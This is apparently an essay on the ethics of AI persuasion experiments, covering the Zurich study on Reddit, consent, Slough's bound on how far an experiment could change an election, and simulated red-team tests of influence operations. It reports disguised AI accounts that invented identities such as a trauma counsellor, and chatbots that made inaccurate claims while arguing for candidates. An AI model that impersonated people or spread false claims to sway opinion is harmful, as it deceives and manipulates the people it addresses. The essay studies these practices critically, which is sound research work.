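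Realism is the best part of the defence, since the small effect that Velez and colleagues found in ordinary use shows how far survey results can mislead. However, realism also limits what researchers can explain. Carlson (2020), in *Field Experiments and Behavioral Theories*, argues that the design of field experiments makes them unsuitable for testing many theories of how people make choices. The Reddit study has this weakness because it was not designed to separate the possible reasons for awarding a delta. A poster who awarded one might have responded to the facts, to an invented biography or simply to a well-written comment.

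### Could people have agreed to it?

The researchers told the moderators that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible. Yet Liu and colleagues obtained their participants' consent and did not reveal who was an AI until the end. Velez and colleagues also obtained consent for their eight weeks of hidden persuasion.

On Reddit, the team could have asked the moderators to announce a six-month study and invite members to sign up. Whenever a participant posted an opinion, a computer would have either chosen a version of the AI to reply or left the post to human commenters. A notice in the thread could have warned other readers that some replies might come from AI. To match the 478 posts the team analysed, about one member in 8,000 would have had to sign up and post once.

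Volunteers would have been more suspicious than ordinary members. If a warning had cut the delta rate by the 46% that Orchinik and Rand found for attitude change, the generic AI's rate would have fallen from 17% to about 9%, still three times the rate the team reported for people. The warning would probably have affected comparisons between the three versions of the AI less, since all volunteers would have received it. The consented study could not have shown exactly how often unsuspecting people change their minds, but that loss is much smaller than the researchers implied when they called disclosure unfeasible.

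The moderators told Retraction Watch that they were "very happy to provide data and aid to researchers", especially those who ask first, so the team had no good reason to assume that asking was pointless. The moderators might still have refused, but if they had done so because the plan would damage the forum, that would have been a reason to change the plan.

Another option is to use a bot that discloses that it is a bot. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) found that its bot had this effect even when people knew it was an AI. Zurich's own political science department helped to fund the work. Openness has drawbacks, however. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) used a declared AI account to comment on YouTube videos, and YouTube removed many of the first comments, probably because they contained links or disclosed that they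 came from a bot. One user replied only "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis. An experiment with an open bot also cannot show what a disguised one could do. Nor does declaring the bot establish consent, because people may know that they are talking to an AI without knowing that they are in a study.

### How far to trust the results

The team reported these results for the 478 posts it analysed, alongside a rate for human comments:

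| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Personalised AI | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Community-aligned AI | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| People | 3% | 2% to 3% |

Awarding a delta is a public act with social meaning, which makes it a more natural measure than a slider in a questionnaire, but it doesn't show how far someone moved. In the team's own example, a poster awards one to a commenter for raising "factors that I previously ignored", which may not mean the poster abandoned the original opinion. Some posters may award a delta out of politeness, and others may change their minds without saying so. The team did not report asking anyone weeks later whether the change had lasted. Deltas also don't measure the effect on silent readers, who are a propagandist's main audience.

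The study had no control group of randomly chosen posts that received no AI comment. Without the AI comment, the post's author might have awarded the delta to someone else, so 137 deltas do not mean that the AI changed 137 minds that would otherwise have stayed the same. Random assignment supports only the comparison between the three versions. In that comparison, personalisation, the most intrusive part of the experiment, had little detectable effect. If the groups were about equal in size, the personalised version could have done anywhere from 7 points worse to 10 points better than the generic one.

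The team also dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts it had commented on, because they had since been deleted. If authors who lost interest were more likely to delete their posts, those who remained would have been unusually willing to award deltas. At the reported rates, the 478 remaining posts produced about 70 deltas. Even if the other 583 had produced none, the AI's overall rate would have been 6.6%, more than twice the human figure. The deletions could have inflated the result considerably, but they probably don't explain all of it.

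#### Was the human comparison fair?

The researchers made some effort to make the comparison fair to human commenters. They counted only direct replies to the post, which have to challenge it, and credited a human comment with any delta awarded in the discussion below it. They also checked that the AI's advantage didn't come from replying early. But the human average includes hasty replies from casual visitors, whereas each AI comment was chosen over 15 others. A more demanding comparison is with individual members who commented regularly and had earned at least 30 deltas. The personalised AI's rate was higher than that of about 98% of them.

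This is good evidence that the AI did better than most experienced commenters, but it had an advantage over honest people because it could claim to be a counsellor in one thread and a survivor in the next. The experiment cannot show how much of its success came from skill and how much from lying. Length and speed may also have mattered, as they did in the contest that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between AI and expert persuaders. For a fair test, the Zurich team could have given randomly chosen posts to skilled people and to an AI, set the same length limit for both, and banned both from inventing experiences.

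#### Who else was a bot?

Forum members asked how the researchers could know that they were talking to people. *I understand your perspective* (2026) used comments on the same forum from before 2016 to be certain that no language model had written them. The Zurich team's human comments were much more recent, and other people's bots may have written some of them.

Undetected bots could bias the result in either direction. If one in ten of the supposedly human comments came from an AI as successful as the generic version, the true rate for people would be about 1.1% instead of 2.7%, and the AI's lead would be larger than reported. But if bots wrote some of the original posts, the deltas they awarded did not reflect a change of mind. The team wrote that no user had said they suspected its comments were AI-generated, but Lee said that Reddit had detected many of the team's accounts, according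 to the Deccan Herald.

### An older dispute

Political scientists have experimented on people without their consent for about a century. *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research* traces the practice to a 1920s Chicago study in which the investigator randomly chose districts to receive registration information and encouragement to vote.

In the best-known online case, which became public in 2014, Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users for a week to test whether moods spread through the site. It showed some users fewer positive posts from friends and others fewer negative ones. Users' own posts changed by only about one emotional word in a thousand, but many people were furious that Facebook had tried to affect their mood without telling them. The company defended the study's purpose but later admitted that it had conducted the study in the wrong way.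 Facebook at least used real posts by users' friends, whereas the Zurich accounts used invented identities.

Both cases caused anger out of proportion to any measured harm to individuals. *Ethics in Field Experimentation* (McDermott and Hatemi, 2020) offers one explanation, that research rules protect individuals but do little for the societies around them. It calls for a new principle, "respect for wider communities", to cover experiments that affect elections, incite uprisings or otherwise reach people far outside the group under study. This principle identifies what was wrong on Reddit even if no member suffered. It is harder to apply than individual consent, though, because members of a community rarely all agree, and almost any public programme affects someone outside it. Read strictly, the principle could block a trial of a useful health leaflet because recipients might discuss it with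 their neighbours.

Covert experiments also have uses that their critics need to account for. A researcher testing whether businesses ignore enquiries from minority customers cannot warn the businesses first, because they would behave better during the test. The people who benefit from the findings may have no other way to prove that they face discrimination.

#### What scholars and citizens accept

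In 2015, the political scientist Scott Desposato studied how acceptable such experiments are to the people who might end up in them. He surveyed 3,000 US residents, chosen to resemble the adult population, and nearly 1,600 current and former members of the American Political Science Association. Each person read about two imaginary experiments. In one, a researcher sent flyers to registered voters and observed what they did. In the other, a researcher made an enquiry to see who would answer, in some versions while posing as a member of the public. Desposato randomly varied details such as the topic and whether the subjects had consented, and asked people to rate how acceptable each experiment was from 1 to 7.

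For the flyers, removing consent lowered the scholars' average rating from 5.33 to 3.48 and the citizens' from 5.27 to 4.47. Most citizens (55%) still found the study at least somewhat acceptable without consent, compared with 72% when subjects had agreed. Because people can accept a study in principle without wanting to be in it, he also asked citizens how they would feel about having been included.

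| Imaginary experiment | Would rather not be in it, with consent | Would rather not be in it, without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Flyer reminding people to floss | 14% | 29% |
| Flyer reminding people to vote | 16% | 20% |
| Flyer about a candidate's drink-driving offence | 30% | 46% |
| Enquiry to a business | 18% | 28% |
| Enquiry to someone selling a home | 20% | 41% |

The topic of a study mattered as well as consent. Nearly half of the citizens did not want to receive the negative flyer as part of a secret study, compared with a fifth for the reminder to vote. Attributing a flyer to a fake organisation made it less acceptable to both groups. Studies of discrimination were rated about 0.3 points higher than studies of less pressing subjects. A plan to debrief participants afterwards and let them remove their data made no detectable difference to how much people disliked a covert study.

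These answers concern hypothetical flyers and enquiries, and only 11% of the scholars whom Desposato contacted completed the questions. Desposato did not ask anyone about an AI posing as a rape survivor. Still, the results make it hard to assume that people would have agreed if asked. A researcher who secretly enrolled 1,000 citizens in the drink-driving study could expect about 460 of them to object to being included.

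In a later study, *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments*, Straub, Burton and colleagues (2024) surveyed 499 American social media users, who on the whole found four real experiments acceptable. But 38% said participants' awareness of the study was extremely important in determining how concerned they were, a higher share than for any other factor. Only 11% said the same about how long the researchers collected data. Making an experiment shorter or smaller may therefore do little to reassure people who object to its secrecy.

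### When a public body could do without consent

A water authority might want to compare two wordings of a letter that reminds customers to read their meters. It would send a letter anyway, both versions would be true and carry the authority's name, and asking for consent would change who read them. If the authority later published what it did, few people would have grounds to complain.

The same authority may be planning a reservoir and want to know whether disguised AI accounts could turn members of a town's online forum against the project. Even if an experiment to test this met the legal requirements for a waiver, it would have to meet several other conditions.

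The experiment should pose no more risk than an ordinary day on the forum, even to the most vulnerable person likely to read a comment. An ethics board cannot judge this from a summary. Hurst conceded that, as a reviewer of the Reddit plan, she might not have foreseen that the AI would pretend to be a trauma therapist. The board should read the AI's instructions and a large sample of test comments before anything goes online, and any later change, such as personalisation, should need its approval.

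**Necessity.** *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) draws on medical studies that deliberately infect healthy people to argue that researchers should verify that no other method could give equivalent results, and document their failed attempts to use alternatives. The authority should therefore run a study with consent first. Suppose it would start monitoring the forum if AI accounts could shift opinion by at least 3 points, and the consented study finds a reliable shift of 4. Since warnings tend to weaken persuasion, a covert study would probably find a larger effect, which would not change the decision. A covert study could help only if the consented study found a shift below 3 points and the true effect might plausibly be above 3. Even then, the medical comparison favours caution, because the people in those studies volunteered.

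**Impersonation.** The accounts should not claim a profession, an ethnicity or a personal history. That would remove the worst feature of the Reddit study, but a covert account on a residents' forum still implies that a resident is writing. For a public authority, this is almost reason enough to reject the design, because the authority would be posing as local people in a debate about its own reservoir, the kind of deception it says it wants to protect the town from.

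**Community permission.** If individuals cannot refuse, someone responsible for them must be able to. Hurst compares forum moderators to a school's administration, whose agreement researchers need before studying the pupils. Straub and Burton (2025), in *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media experiments*, also want users and platforms to help govern such research. The authority could ask a panel of forum members to review the plan. Alternatively, Desposato suggests a standing panel whose members agree to covert experiments over a long period without learning the details or timing. That would restore much of the choice that a covert study removes, although panel members might become more wary.

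**Later disclosure.** The authority should tell everyone affected as soon as the measurements are complete, show them which comments were its own and let them withdraw their data. It should also label those comments in the threads, because people may keep reading them for years. Desposato's results suggest that many people will still object, so a promise to disclose later cannot justify the secrecy.

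The meter letter easily meets all of these conditions. The reservoir study fails on impersonation and probably on necessity, since a study of residents who agreed beforehand to take part could answer most of the question. If the reservoir were an issue in an upcoming local election, the experiment could affect people who had never visited the forum.

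## Keeping an experiment from changing an election

An influence experiment can harm people outside it even if every participant consents. Suppose an electoral commission tests how far a candidate's chatbot can sway volunteers in one constituency before polling day. If enough volunteers change their votes to alter the result, the experiment will have changed who represents everyone in the constituency, including people who never agreed to it. Volunteers can accept a risk to themselves, but not on behalf of their neighbours. This problem remains even if the chatbot is honest, because accurate arguments can also change the result.

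### The Montana mailer

In October 2014, three political scientists at Stanford University and Dartmouth College sent 102,780 postcards to registered voters in Montana. The cards placed the candidates for two seats on the state's Supreme Court on a scale from liberal to conservative, with Barack Obama and Mitt Romney as reference points. About a quarter of voters in the June primary had left both contests blank, and the researchers wanted to know whether information about the candidates' ideology would lead more people to vote in them. But these court elections were officially nonpartisan. The cards also carried the title "Voter Information Guide" and the state's Great Seal, which the researchers had no permission to use.

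Complaints began as soon as the cards arrived. Within a week, the presidents of both universities had signed a letter asking voters to ignore the card and accepting that "no research study should risk disrupting an election". Stanford paid $51,343 to mail the letter. In May 2015, Montana's Commissioner of Political Practices, the state's campaign regulator, ruled in *McCulloch v. Stanford and Dartmouth* that the universities and their researchers had spent money on an election without registering or reporting it. The universities settled in 2017 for $13,599.58 and continued to deny any violation. According to The Dartmouth's *Political study spurs controversy in Montana* (2014), the researchers had sent similar cards to about 210,000 voters in California and New Hampshire without causing controversy.

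No ethics board reviewed the Montana study. Dartmouth's board had exempted an earlier version for New Hampshire from full review, and Stanford's had seen neither version. Johnson (2018), who examined the study's ethics for the state, doubts in *Protecting the Community* that a proper review would have helped. Johnson argues that boards focus on risks to individuals, and a postcard poses little risk to its recipient.

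The researchers had considered how the experiment might affect the result. They thought both races were safe because neither had been close in June, when the same candidates ran. They also sent more cards to liberal-leaning voters (64,265) than to conservative-leaning ones (38,515), because they expected fewer liberals to vote and wanted the extra votes on each side to cancel out. Neither precaution was reliable. After June, outside conservative groups spent $1.36 million supporting one challenger, and Johnson told the commissioner that the turnout assumptions "amounted to guesswork".

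### Slough's upper bound

Slough (2024), in *Making a Difference*, replaced this kind of judgement with a calculation that researchers can do before a study begins. To avoid changing who wins office, researchers work out the largest share of a district's votes that their experiment could change, then compare it with a cautious forecast of the winning margin.

To count the people an experiment affects, researchers start with what would have happened without it. If the commission builds its own chatbot, nobody would otherwise have talked to it, so everyone who hears its arguments counts. If a party was going to use the chatbot anyway and the researchers only randomise who gets it, the people who count are those who get it, or miss it, because of the randomisation. In 2010, Facebook showed about 60 million American users a message about voting that included their friends, and showed another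 1.2 million a plainer message or none. One of the researchers indicated in an interview that, without the experiment, all of these users would have seen the message that included their friends, so Slough (2023), in the appendix to *Making a Difference*, counts only the 1.2 million.

Researchers then decide how far the effects could spread. The basic formula assumes that the experiment can change only the votes of people whose own treatment it changes. Their partners, neighbours and friends vote as they would have done anyway. Under that assumption, the maximum aggregate electoral impact (MAEI) in a district is

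MAEI_d = max { Σ_c E[a_c(0)] × |S^cd_10 ∪ S^cd_01| ÷ n_d , Σ_c (1 − E[a_c(0)]) × |S^cd_10 ∪ S^cd_01| ÷ n_d }

where

- d is the district, and n_d is the number of registered voters in it;
- c is a cluster, meaning a group that researchers assign together, such as a household, and Σ_c adds up all the clusters in the district (if researchers assign people one by one, each cluster is one voter);
- S^cd_10 is the set of voters in cluster c who receive the influence attempt only because of the experiment, and S^cd_01 is the set who miss it only because of the experiment;
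- ∪ combines the two sets, and the vertical bars count the people in them;
- a_c(0) is 1 if a voter would support the expected winner without the influence attempt and 0 if the voter would do anything else, including stay at home, and E[a_c(0)] is the expected average, or the share who would support the expected winner;
- max means taking the larger of the two results.

The first expression covers votes that the expected winner could lose, and the second covers votes that they could gain. Slough deliberately assumes the most extreme response, in which every vote that could change does. Earlier studies mostly report average effects, and a small average can hide large effects in opposite directions.

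Nobody knows E[a_c(0)] in advance, but setting it to 1 gives the most cautious answer. The formula then reduces to the number of people affected divided by the number of registered voters. Setting it to one half halves the bound, but the bound can then be too low where many people do not vote. Suppose half the participants would have supported the winner and half would have stayed at home. If all of them voted for the runner-up instead, the margin would shrink by an average of 1.5 votes per participant, but the formula would allow for only one.

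The last step is the decision rule. ψ_d is the margin of victory as a share of registered voters. Researchers take a low forecast of it, written with a line under the ψ, such that the true margin has only a 5% chance of being smaller. They go ahead only if

2 × MAEI_d < ψ̲_d

The doubling accounts for voters who switch from the winner to the runner-up. Each switch lowers the winner's total by one and raises the runner-up's by one, which narrows the margin by two votes.

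The Montana study sent cards to 15.2% of the state's 674,264 registered voters. The cautious bound on the change in the margin is twice the number of recipients, or 205,560 votes, and only 373,831 people voted. For the study to pass, even a low forecast would have had to put the winner more than 55 percentage points ahead, at about 78% to 22%.

### A chatbot study in one constituency

Suppose the commission's constituency has 80,000 registered voters, of whom 48,000 are likely to vote. Forecasters expect the leading candidate to win by 28,800 votes to 19,200, a lead of 9,600. Forecasts for single constituencies are often poor, though, and the forecasters see a 5% chance that the lead will be below 3,200 votes, or 4% of registered voters.

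The commission plans to have 1,200 people talk to a chatbot that argues for the runner-up. Another 1,200 will talk about gardening, which should not affect their votes. The MAEI is 1,200 ÷ 80,000, or 1.5%. If everyone in the first group switched from the leader to the runner-up, the result would be 27,600 to 20,400. The lead would fall from 9,600 to 7,200, a change of 2,400 votes, or 3% of registered voters. This is below the 4% limit, so the study passes.

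The conclusion changes if participants influence other people. Slough allows for influence within households by counting every registered voter in each cluster that the experiment reaches. She allows for wider influence by adding π_c, the share of voters in every other cluster who researchers estimate might respond.

| Who might change their vote | Voters affected | Largest change in the margin | Verdict |
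|---|---|---|---|
| Participants only | 1,200 | 2,400 votes (3%) | Passes |
| Everyone in their households, with two voters in each | 2,400 | 4,800 votes (6%) | Fails |
| Their households and a tenth of all other voters | 10,160 | 20,320 votes (25.4%) | Fails |

The study fails Slough's rule once every three participants, on average, influence one other voter. The commission could solve the problem of influence within households by having fewer than 800 people talk to the persuasive chatbot, one from each household. With good first ratings, the study could still detect a shift of a little over 2 points using groups of nearly 800. Using fewer participants would not help if one of them posted the chatbot's best arguments on a busy local forum. If the effects could reach every voter, Slough's rule would forbid the study in any contested election. The commission therefore has a practical reason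 to ask participants not to share their conversations until after the vote, although it cannot enforce this.

### Chatbots that argued for real candidates

Lin and colleagues faced this risk in a study published in *Nature* in December 2025. They had AI models argue for one of the two main candidates in three national elections, chosen at random for each participant. The chatbots backed Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the United States, Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre in Canada, and Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki in Poland. Gizmodo's *Chatbots show promise in swaying voters, researchers find* gives the exact American sample. The other details in the table come mainly from Science in Poland's interview with a co-author, Gabriela Czarnek, *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*.

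| Election | Participants | Timing | Change in support on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president, November 2024 | 2,306 | About two months before | 3.9 points towards Harris among likely Trump voters; 2.3 points towards Trump among likely Harris voters |
| Canadian parliament, April 2025 | More than 1,500 | The last week | Nearly three times the US effect |
| Polish president, May 2025 | More than 2,100 | The last two weeks | About three times the US effect |

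*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that participants exchanged three rounds of messages with the model and that about a third of the effect in the American experiment remained a month later. The researchers ran a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where the effects reached double digits. Preventing the models from using facts cut the effect by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland.

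Several features of the design limited the danger to the elections, whether or not the researchers chose them for that reason. The samples were small, the chatbots argued for both sides, and participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the US conversations took place about two months before the vote. That left time for much of the effect to fade.

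For the American study, the relevant districts are the states, because they decide who becomes president. Even if all 2,306 participants had lived in Wisconsin, which Trump won by about 29,000 votes, they could have moved its margin by at most 4,612. In Poland, about 2,100 participants could have moved the margin by about 4,200, but Nawrocki won the run-off by about 370,000. To reverse that result, each participant would also have had to change the votes of almost 90 other people.

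Canada is the difficult case because its voters elect members of parliament in 343 separate districts, so even a small national sample could affect the result in one of them. A sample of 1,500 spread evenly across the districts would have put four or five people in each, enough to move a margin by up to ten votes. The Liberals won the Quebec district of Terrebonne by a single vote in the official count. The study may not have reached anyone there, so this is not evidence that it changed the result.

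These calculations use the bound, which is much larger than the likely effect. The senior author, David Rand, said that about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland and one in 25 in the United States reported a change in how they intended to vote, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. That is about 210 people in Poland and 92 in the United States, and they did not all move in the same direction. The final margins also can't justify running the study, because researchers have to decide before anyone votes, which is why Slough's rule relies on forecasts.

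### Ways to lower the risk

**Spreading the sample.** If the commission recruited its 1,200 persuasion participants from 20 constituencies of the same size, it would have 60 in each, and the largest change in any margin would fall from 2,400 votes to 120. But the study could then affect 20 elections, any of which might turn out to be close. Before Brazil's 2016 local elections, researchers gave 2,400 voters in 46 municipalities information about their local governments' performance. The bound on the experiment's effect was below 1% of registered voters in every municipality, yet Slough found that only 11 of the 46 passed the rule, largely because past results there predicted the next margin poorly. Five votes decided one of the mayoral races, and nobody can tell whether the experiment affected it.

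Researchers also have to check every contest on the ballot. A 1998 study of voter turnout in New Haven assigned 18,580 people to receive visits, calls or letters. Those people made up 1% of Connecticut's registered voters but 35% of the city's.

**Choosing safe seats.** Slough simulated the rule for Colorado's 2018 elections. It would have ruled out any experiment in 33 of 65 state House seats and two of seven US House seats, but researchers could have treated thousands of people in the most lopsided districts. Results from safe seats are less relevant to the commission, because voters there may change their minds easily if their vote seems unlikely to matter, or may be unusually loyal to one party. A safe seat can also become competitive, as the late spending in Montana showed, so the commission should update its forecast just before the study starts. Proportional representation offers fewer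 safe contests, because a small change in votes can decide who gets the last seat.

**Arguing for both sides.** The commission could assign 600 people to a chatbot for one candidate and 600 to a chatbot for the other. If one chatbot persuaded one in ten people to switch to its candidate, and the other was less persuasive by the same proportion as in Lin's American study, about 60 people would switch one way and 35 the other. The margin would move by about 50 votes, instead of 240 if all 1,200 people had talked to the stronger chatbot. Balance is worth having, but it depends on the two effects being similar, which is part of what the experiment is meant to find out. It does not lower Slough's bound, which is calculated without assuming which way people will move.

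**Waiting until after the vote** is the only option that removes the risk to the election in question. Some influence may last until the next election, but most of it will probably have faded by then, and Slough's bound still applies as long as the district boundaries and the assumptions about spillovers stay the same. However, the commission loses the chance to study people who are still deciding. People who have just voted may defend their choice, and they no longer hear counterarguments from the campaign.

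That loss matters if the commission wants to know what a chatbot could do in the last week of a campaign. It matters much less for comparing models or testing a warning label, since the versions being compared would face the same kind of voter, so the commission should wait in those cases. If it cannot wait, it should use a small sample, run the experiment in safe seats, and have the chatbot argue for both sides. It should combine all three measures because each fails in different circumstances.

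### The profession's rules

The American Political Science Association (APSA) began work on new ethical principles in 2017 and adopted them in April 2020. An earlier draft, APSA's *Principles of Ethics for Human Subjects Research and Guidance*, generally barred researchers from trying to influence an election or any other political process unless the "directly affected parties" consented. Under the draft, interventions should also be non-partisan and truthful, with no more than a minimal risk of affecting political outcomes.

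A committee of Evidence in Governance and Politics (EGAP), the research network to which Humphreys belongs, objected to the draft. Nickerson, Platas and colleagues pointed out in *EGAP Committee Memo on the Report of the APSA Ad-Hoc Committee* that an election affects too many people for researchers to obtain consent from all of them. Taken literally, the draft would have ruled out almost any study that affected politics in any way. It also failed to distinguish researchers who intervene purely for science from those who study a real campaign, which may legitimately try to change the result. The committee also wanted "partisan" defined, because an accurate fact-check may hurt one party more than the other, while an experiment designed to lower turnout among all voters would be non-partisan but still unacceptable. Some members feared that journal editors or ethics boards would use the vague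 wording to block field experiments.

The final text, APSA's *Principles and Guidance for Human Subjects Research*, is closer to what the committee wanted. Under it, researchers should generally not compromise the integrity of political processes without the consent of the people "directly engaged" by the research, meaning those who receive the intervention or supply the data. A study without consent may still be acceptable if it poses minimal risk. One example is Facebook advertisements that reproduce campaign material, as long as researchers do not run them "at a scale liable to alter electoral outcomes" or spread false information. Studies of campaigns run by others usually fall outside the principle, but researchers who partner with those campaigns must still consider the wider effects of the partnership.

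The change made the principle workable but weakened the protection for people who don't take part. Under the final wording, participants' consent can excuse an effect on an election, even though most voters never agreed to the experiment. The guidance also exempts laboratory experiments in which informed volunteers change their opinions and, "however unlikely", later vote differently. That exemption was reasonable when laboratory experiments had a few hundred students, but it is less reasonable for online experiments, which can be as large as the AI Security Institute's, with 76,977 participants. An ethics board should not exempt such a study merely because it uses a questionnaire.

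The principles include no method for judging whether an experiment's scale is "liable" to change a result. Slough examined the preregistered plans for 129 electoral experiments and found only two plans that addressed the possibility of changing an outcome.

### Is the rule too strict or too lax?

The rule seems too strict because no experiment changes every participant's vote. If one in ten of the commission's participants changed their vote, the margin would move by 240 votes, a tenth of the bound. Slough argues that researchers run experiments because they do not know the effect, so they should not assume it is small when deciding whether the experiment is safe. This argument is convincing for a new method of persuasion, but less so for a chatbot that has already been studied many times.

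Slough's rule is hardest to defend in a large, close race. Suppose either candidate might win a national election with 20 million voters, and the forecast margin has a standard error of 800,000 votes. A study of 2,100 people could change the result only if the margin were within 4,200 votes, which has a probability of about 0.4%. The rule would still forbid the study, because the other candidate wins at the low end of the forecast. The Polish experiment was close to this situation. In such cases, it would make more sense to calculate the probability that the margin will be small enough for the experiment to change the result, and to set a limit on that probability.

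Other critics argue that some election results deserve to change, since an experiment that exposes corrupt mayors might leave a town better off. Slough replies that a researcher who was sure of this would target swing voters and would not withhold the information from a control group. Randomisation makes sense only if the researcher cannot reach everyone and does not know whom to target, and a researcher in that position is rarely certain which result is best. Researchers are also responsible for the effects of their own studies, even though sports results and the weather may affect elections too.

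The rule may also be too lax. It allows a 5% chance that the margin will be smaller than the low forecast. If 20 constituencies each only just passed, the commission should expect one of them to have a margin small enough that the experiment could, in theory, have changed the winner. A study across many constituencies should therefore meet a stricter limit in each. The rule also treats a win by one vote the same as a win by 10,000, although a narrow win can weaken a politician's authority.

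A more basic objection is that outsiders should not influence a community's election, whatever the margin. Montana's voters were angry before anyone had counted a vote. The researchers argued that undisclosed vote-seeking was acceptable in a race that wasn't close, but the commissioner called this argument "naive." Slough acknowledges that an experiment that passes the rule may still be unethical for other reasons. An experiment can break campaign law or mislead voters about who is addressing them even if it doesn't change the result.

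### A public body's neutrality

This objection is much stronger for a public body. British officials must stay impartial, and during an election their work must not compete with the campaign for attention. Slough's rule would let the commission test its chatbot on 50 people in the safest seat in the country. But a state body would still have told 50 citizens whom to vote for, which would breach its duty of neutrality even if the election result didn't change.

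Arguing for both candidates makes the study fairer overall, but each participant still hears the state support only one. The chatbots may also treat the two sides unequally. In all three countries Lin studied, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting their opponents. If a government's chatbot showed the same pattern, conservative candidates could complain that the state had represented them with worse arguments, and liberal candidates could complain that it had misled voters at their expense.

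The Montana researchers could apologise for borrowing the state's authority when they used its seal, but a public body always has that authority. If the commission names itself, participants may take the chatbot's advice as official, but if it hides its role, it is secretly campaigning with public money. Montana ruled that the postcards were election spending, and the same reasoning would make the commission a campaign spender in an election it is supposed to oversee.

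Passing the work to a university would not solve this if the commission designed and paid for the study, since the persuasion would not happen without the commission. Permission from an election authority is useful, and Montana's commissioner advised researchers to request an official opinion beforehand. But APSA warns that researchers remain responsible even with such approval, because a corrupt authority might allow only studies that help the government. When the election authority runs the experiment, an independent reviewer, such as a panel that includes every party on the ballot, should review the plan.

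A public body should not have AI argue for real candidates while people can still vote for them. It can use invented candidates, or candidates from a past election who are no longer standing. Voters have no existing opinion of invented candidates, so experiments that use them would overstate AI's effect on voters. Those experiments would still be good enough for comparing models or testing warnings.

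The choice of policy needs similar care, because the rail fare freeze in the regulator's study might be harmless a year before an election but become one party's main promise by the last month. The regulator should finish its conversations and debriefing before the official campaign begins, and stop early if the government calls a snap election. It should also set the publication date in advance, so that nobody can accuse it of timing the results to help one side. In the European Union, it would also have to check whether its chatbot counts as a high-risk system for influencing votes.

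## Testing influence operations without producing usable propaganda

An influence operation is an organised, usually disguised, campaign to shift opinion or behaviour. Suppose an interior ministry fears that a foreign government will use AI accounts to make people in a river valley distrust official flood warnings. It could ask a red team, a group authorised to act as the adversary, to test how much harm such a campaign could do and which defences would limit it. A realistic test would leave the ministry with false messages, a list of the residents most likely to believe them and a record of which messages worked. Anyone who obtained those files could use them against the residents with little further work.

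This danger comes from the files themselves, so consent and debriefing do not reduce it. Theft or careless publication could release the files, and a later government could use them on its own citizens.

### Closed simulations

A simulated audience cannot be harmed, and the test does not need a real platform. IO Factory, which Olejnik and colleagues released in August 2026, runs a campaign on a simulated social network with three kinds of AI agent. Agents acting as ordinary users read, post and follow one another, operators run the campaign's accounts, and a manager with no account guides the operators.

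The system keeps a record of every step between a post and its effect. A post can influence a simulated user only if it appears in front of that user and the system logs the encounter as an exposure. A language model then judges the post, and a fixed formula converts its judgement into a change in the user's attitude, on a scale from 0 to 10:

Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

where

- Δ is the change in attitude from one exposure;
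- p is how persuasive the judge considers the post, and γ is how confident the judge is;
- τ is how much the user trusts the source;
- u is how readily this user changes;
- r is a weight that shrinks when the user sees the same post again;
- λ is how quickly this particular attitude can change;
- d is the direction in which the post pushes.

Suppose the judge gives a post 0.5 for persuasiveness with a confidence of 0.8, the user's trust in the source is 0.6, λ is 0.1 and the other factors are 1. The user's attitude then moves by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.024 points.

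Attitudes on the simulated network can drift without a campaign, so each campaign run has a matched run with the same users, platform and rules but no operators or manager. The effect, which the researchers call directional lift, is the movement towards the campaign's goal in the campaign run minus the movement in the matched run. If a campaign aimed to lower trust in flood warnings, and average trust fell from 6.0 to 5.5 with the campaign and to 5.8 without it, the lift would be 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 points.

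The main tests used 10,000 simulated users, 1,000 operators and 13 matched pairs of runs. The campaigns raised trust in Russia by 0.130 points and support for eating insects by 0.132, and lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336. All three effects were statistically significant, but this means only that the simulator reliably produces a difference. With enough runs, even a trivial difference would become significant. A larger run, with 100,000 users and 10,000 operators, showed only that the system could run at that size.

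Olejnik and colleagues do not treat these scores as estimates of real-world persuasion, because the formula depends on λ, a value the researchers choose. Doubling λ would roughly double the lift. In the public-institutions runs, 90.4% of processed exposures changed a user's attitude, which is hard to imagine in a real audience. A single model, Google's Gemma 4, wrote the posts, played the users and judged the posts, so it may have favoured its own style.

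The simulator is more useful for finding where a defence would act. The ministry could limit how often posts from new accounts appear in simulated feeds, then count how many exposures remain. If the limit halves exposures whatever value the ministry gives λ, the result does not depend on a guess about how easily people change their minds, though it still depends on the simulated feed resembling a real one.

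Capture the Narrative, a competition at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, used human attackers. *On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes how 108 student teams spent four weeks building bots to sway a presidential election in the fictional Republic of Kingston. The bots posted 7,068,206 times, about 60% of everything on the platform, to an electorate of 4,000 simulated citizens. The left-leaning candidate, Victor Hawthorne, narrowly won. In *Capturing the narrative* (Open Forum, 2026), the organisers report that when they reran the election without the bots, his opponent, Marina Castillo, won with a swing of 1.78%. The university's own account puts the shift at 1.7%.

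People can find weaknesses that a simulation's designers overlooked, but they also choose tactics that score well. The scoring rewarded likes and reposts as well as changed opinions, and most teams ended up posting in bulk instead of trying to persuade carefully. A real adversary that cared only about votes might behave differently.

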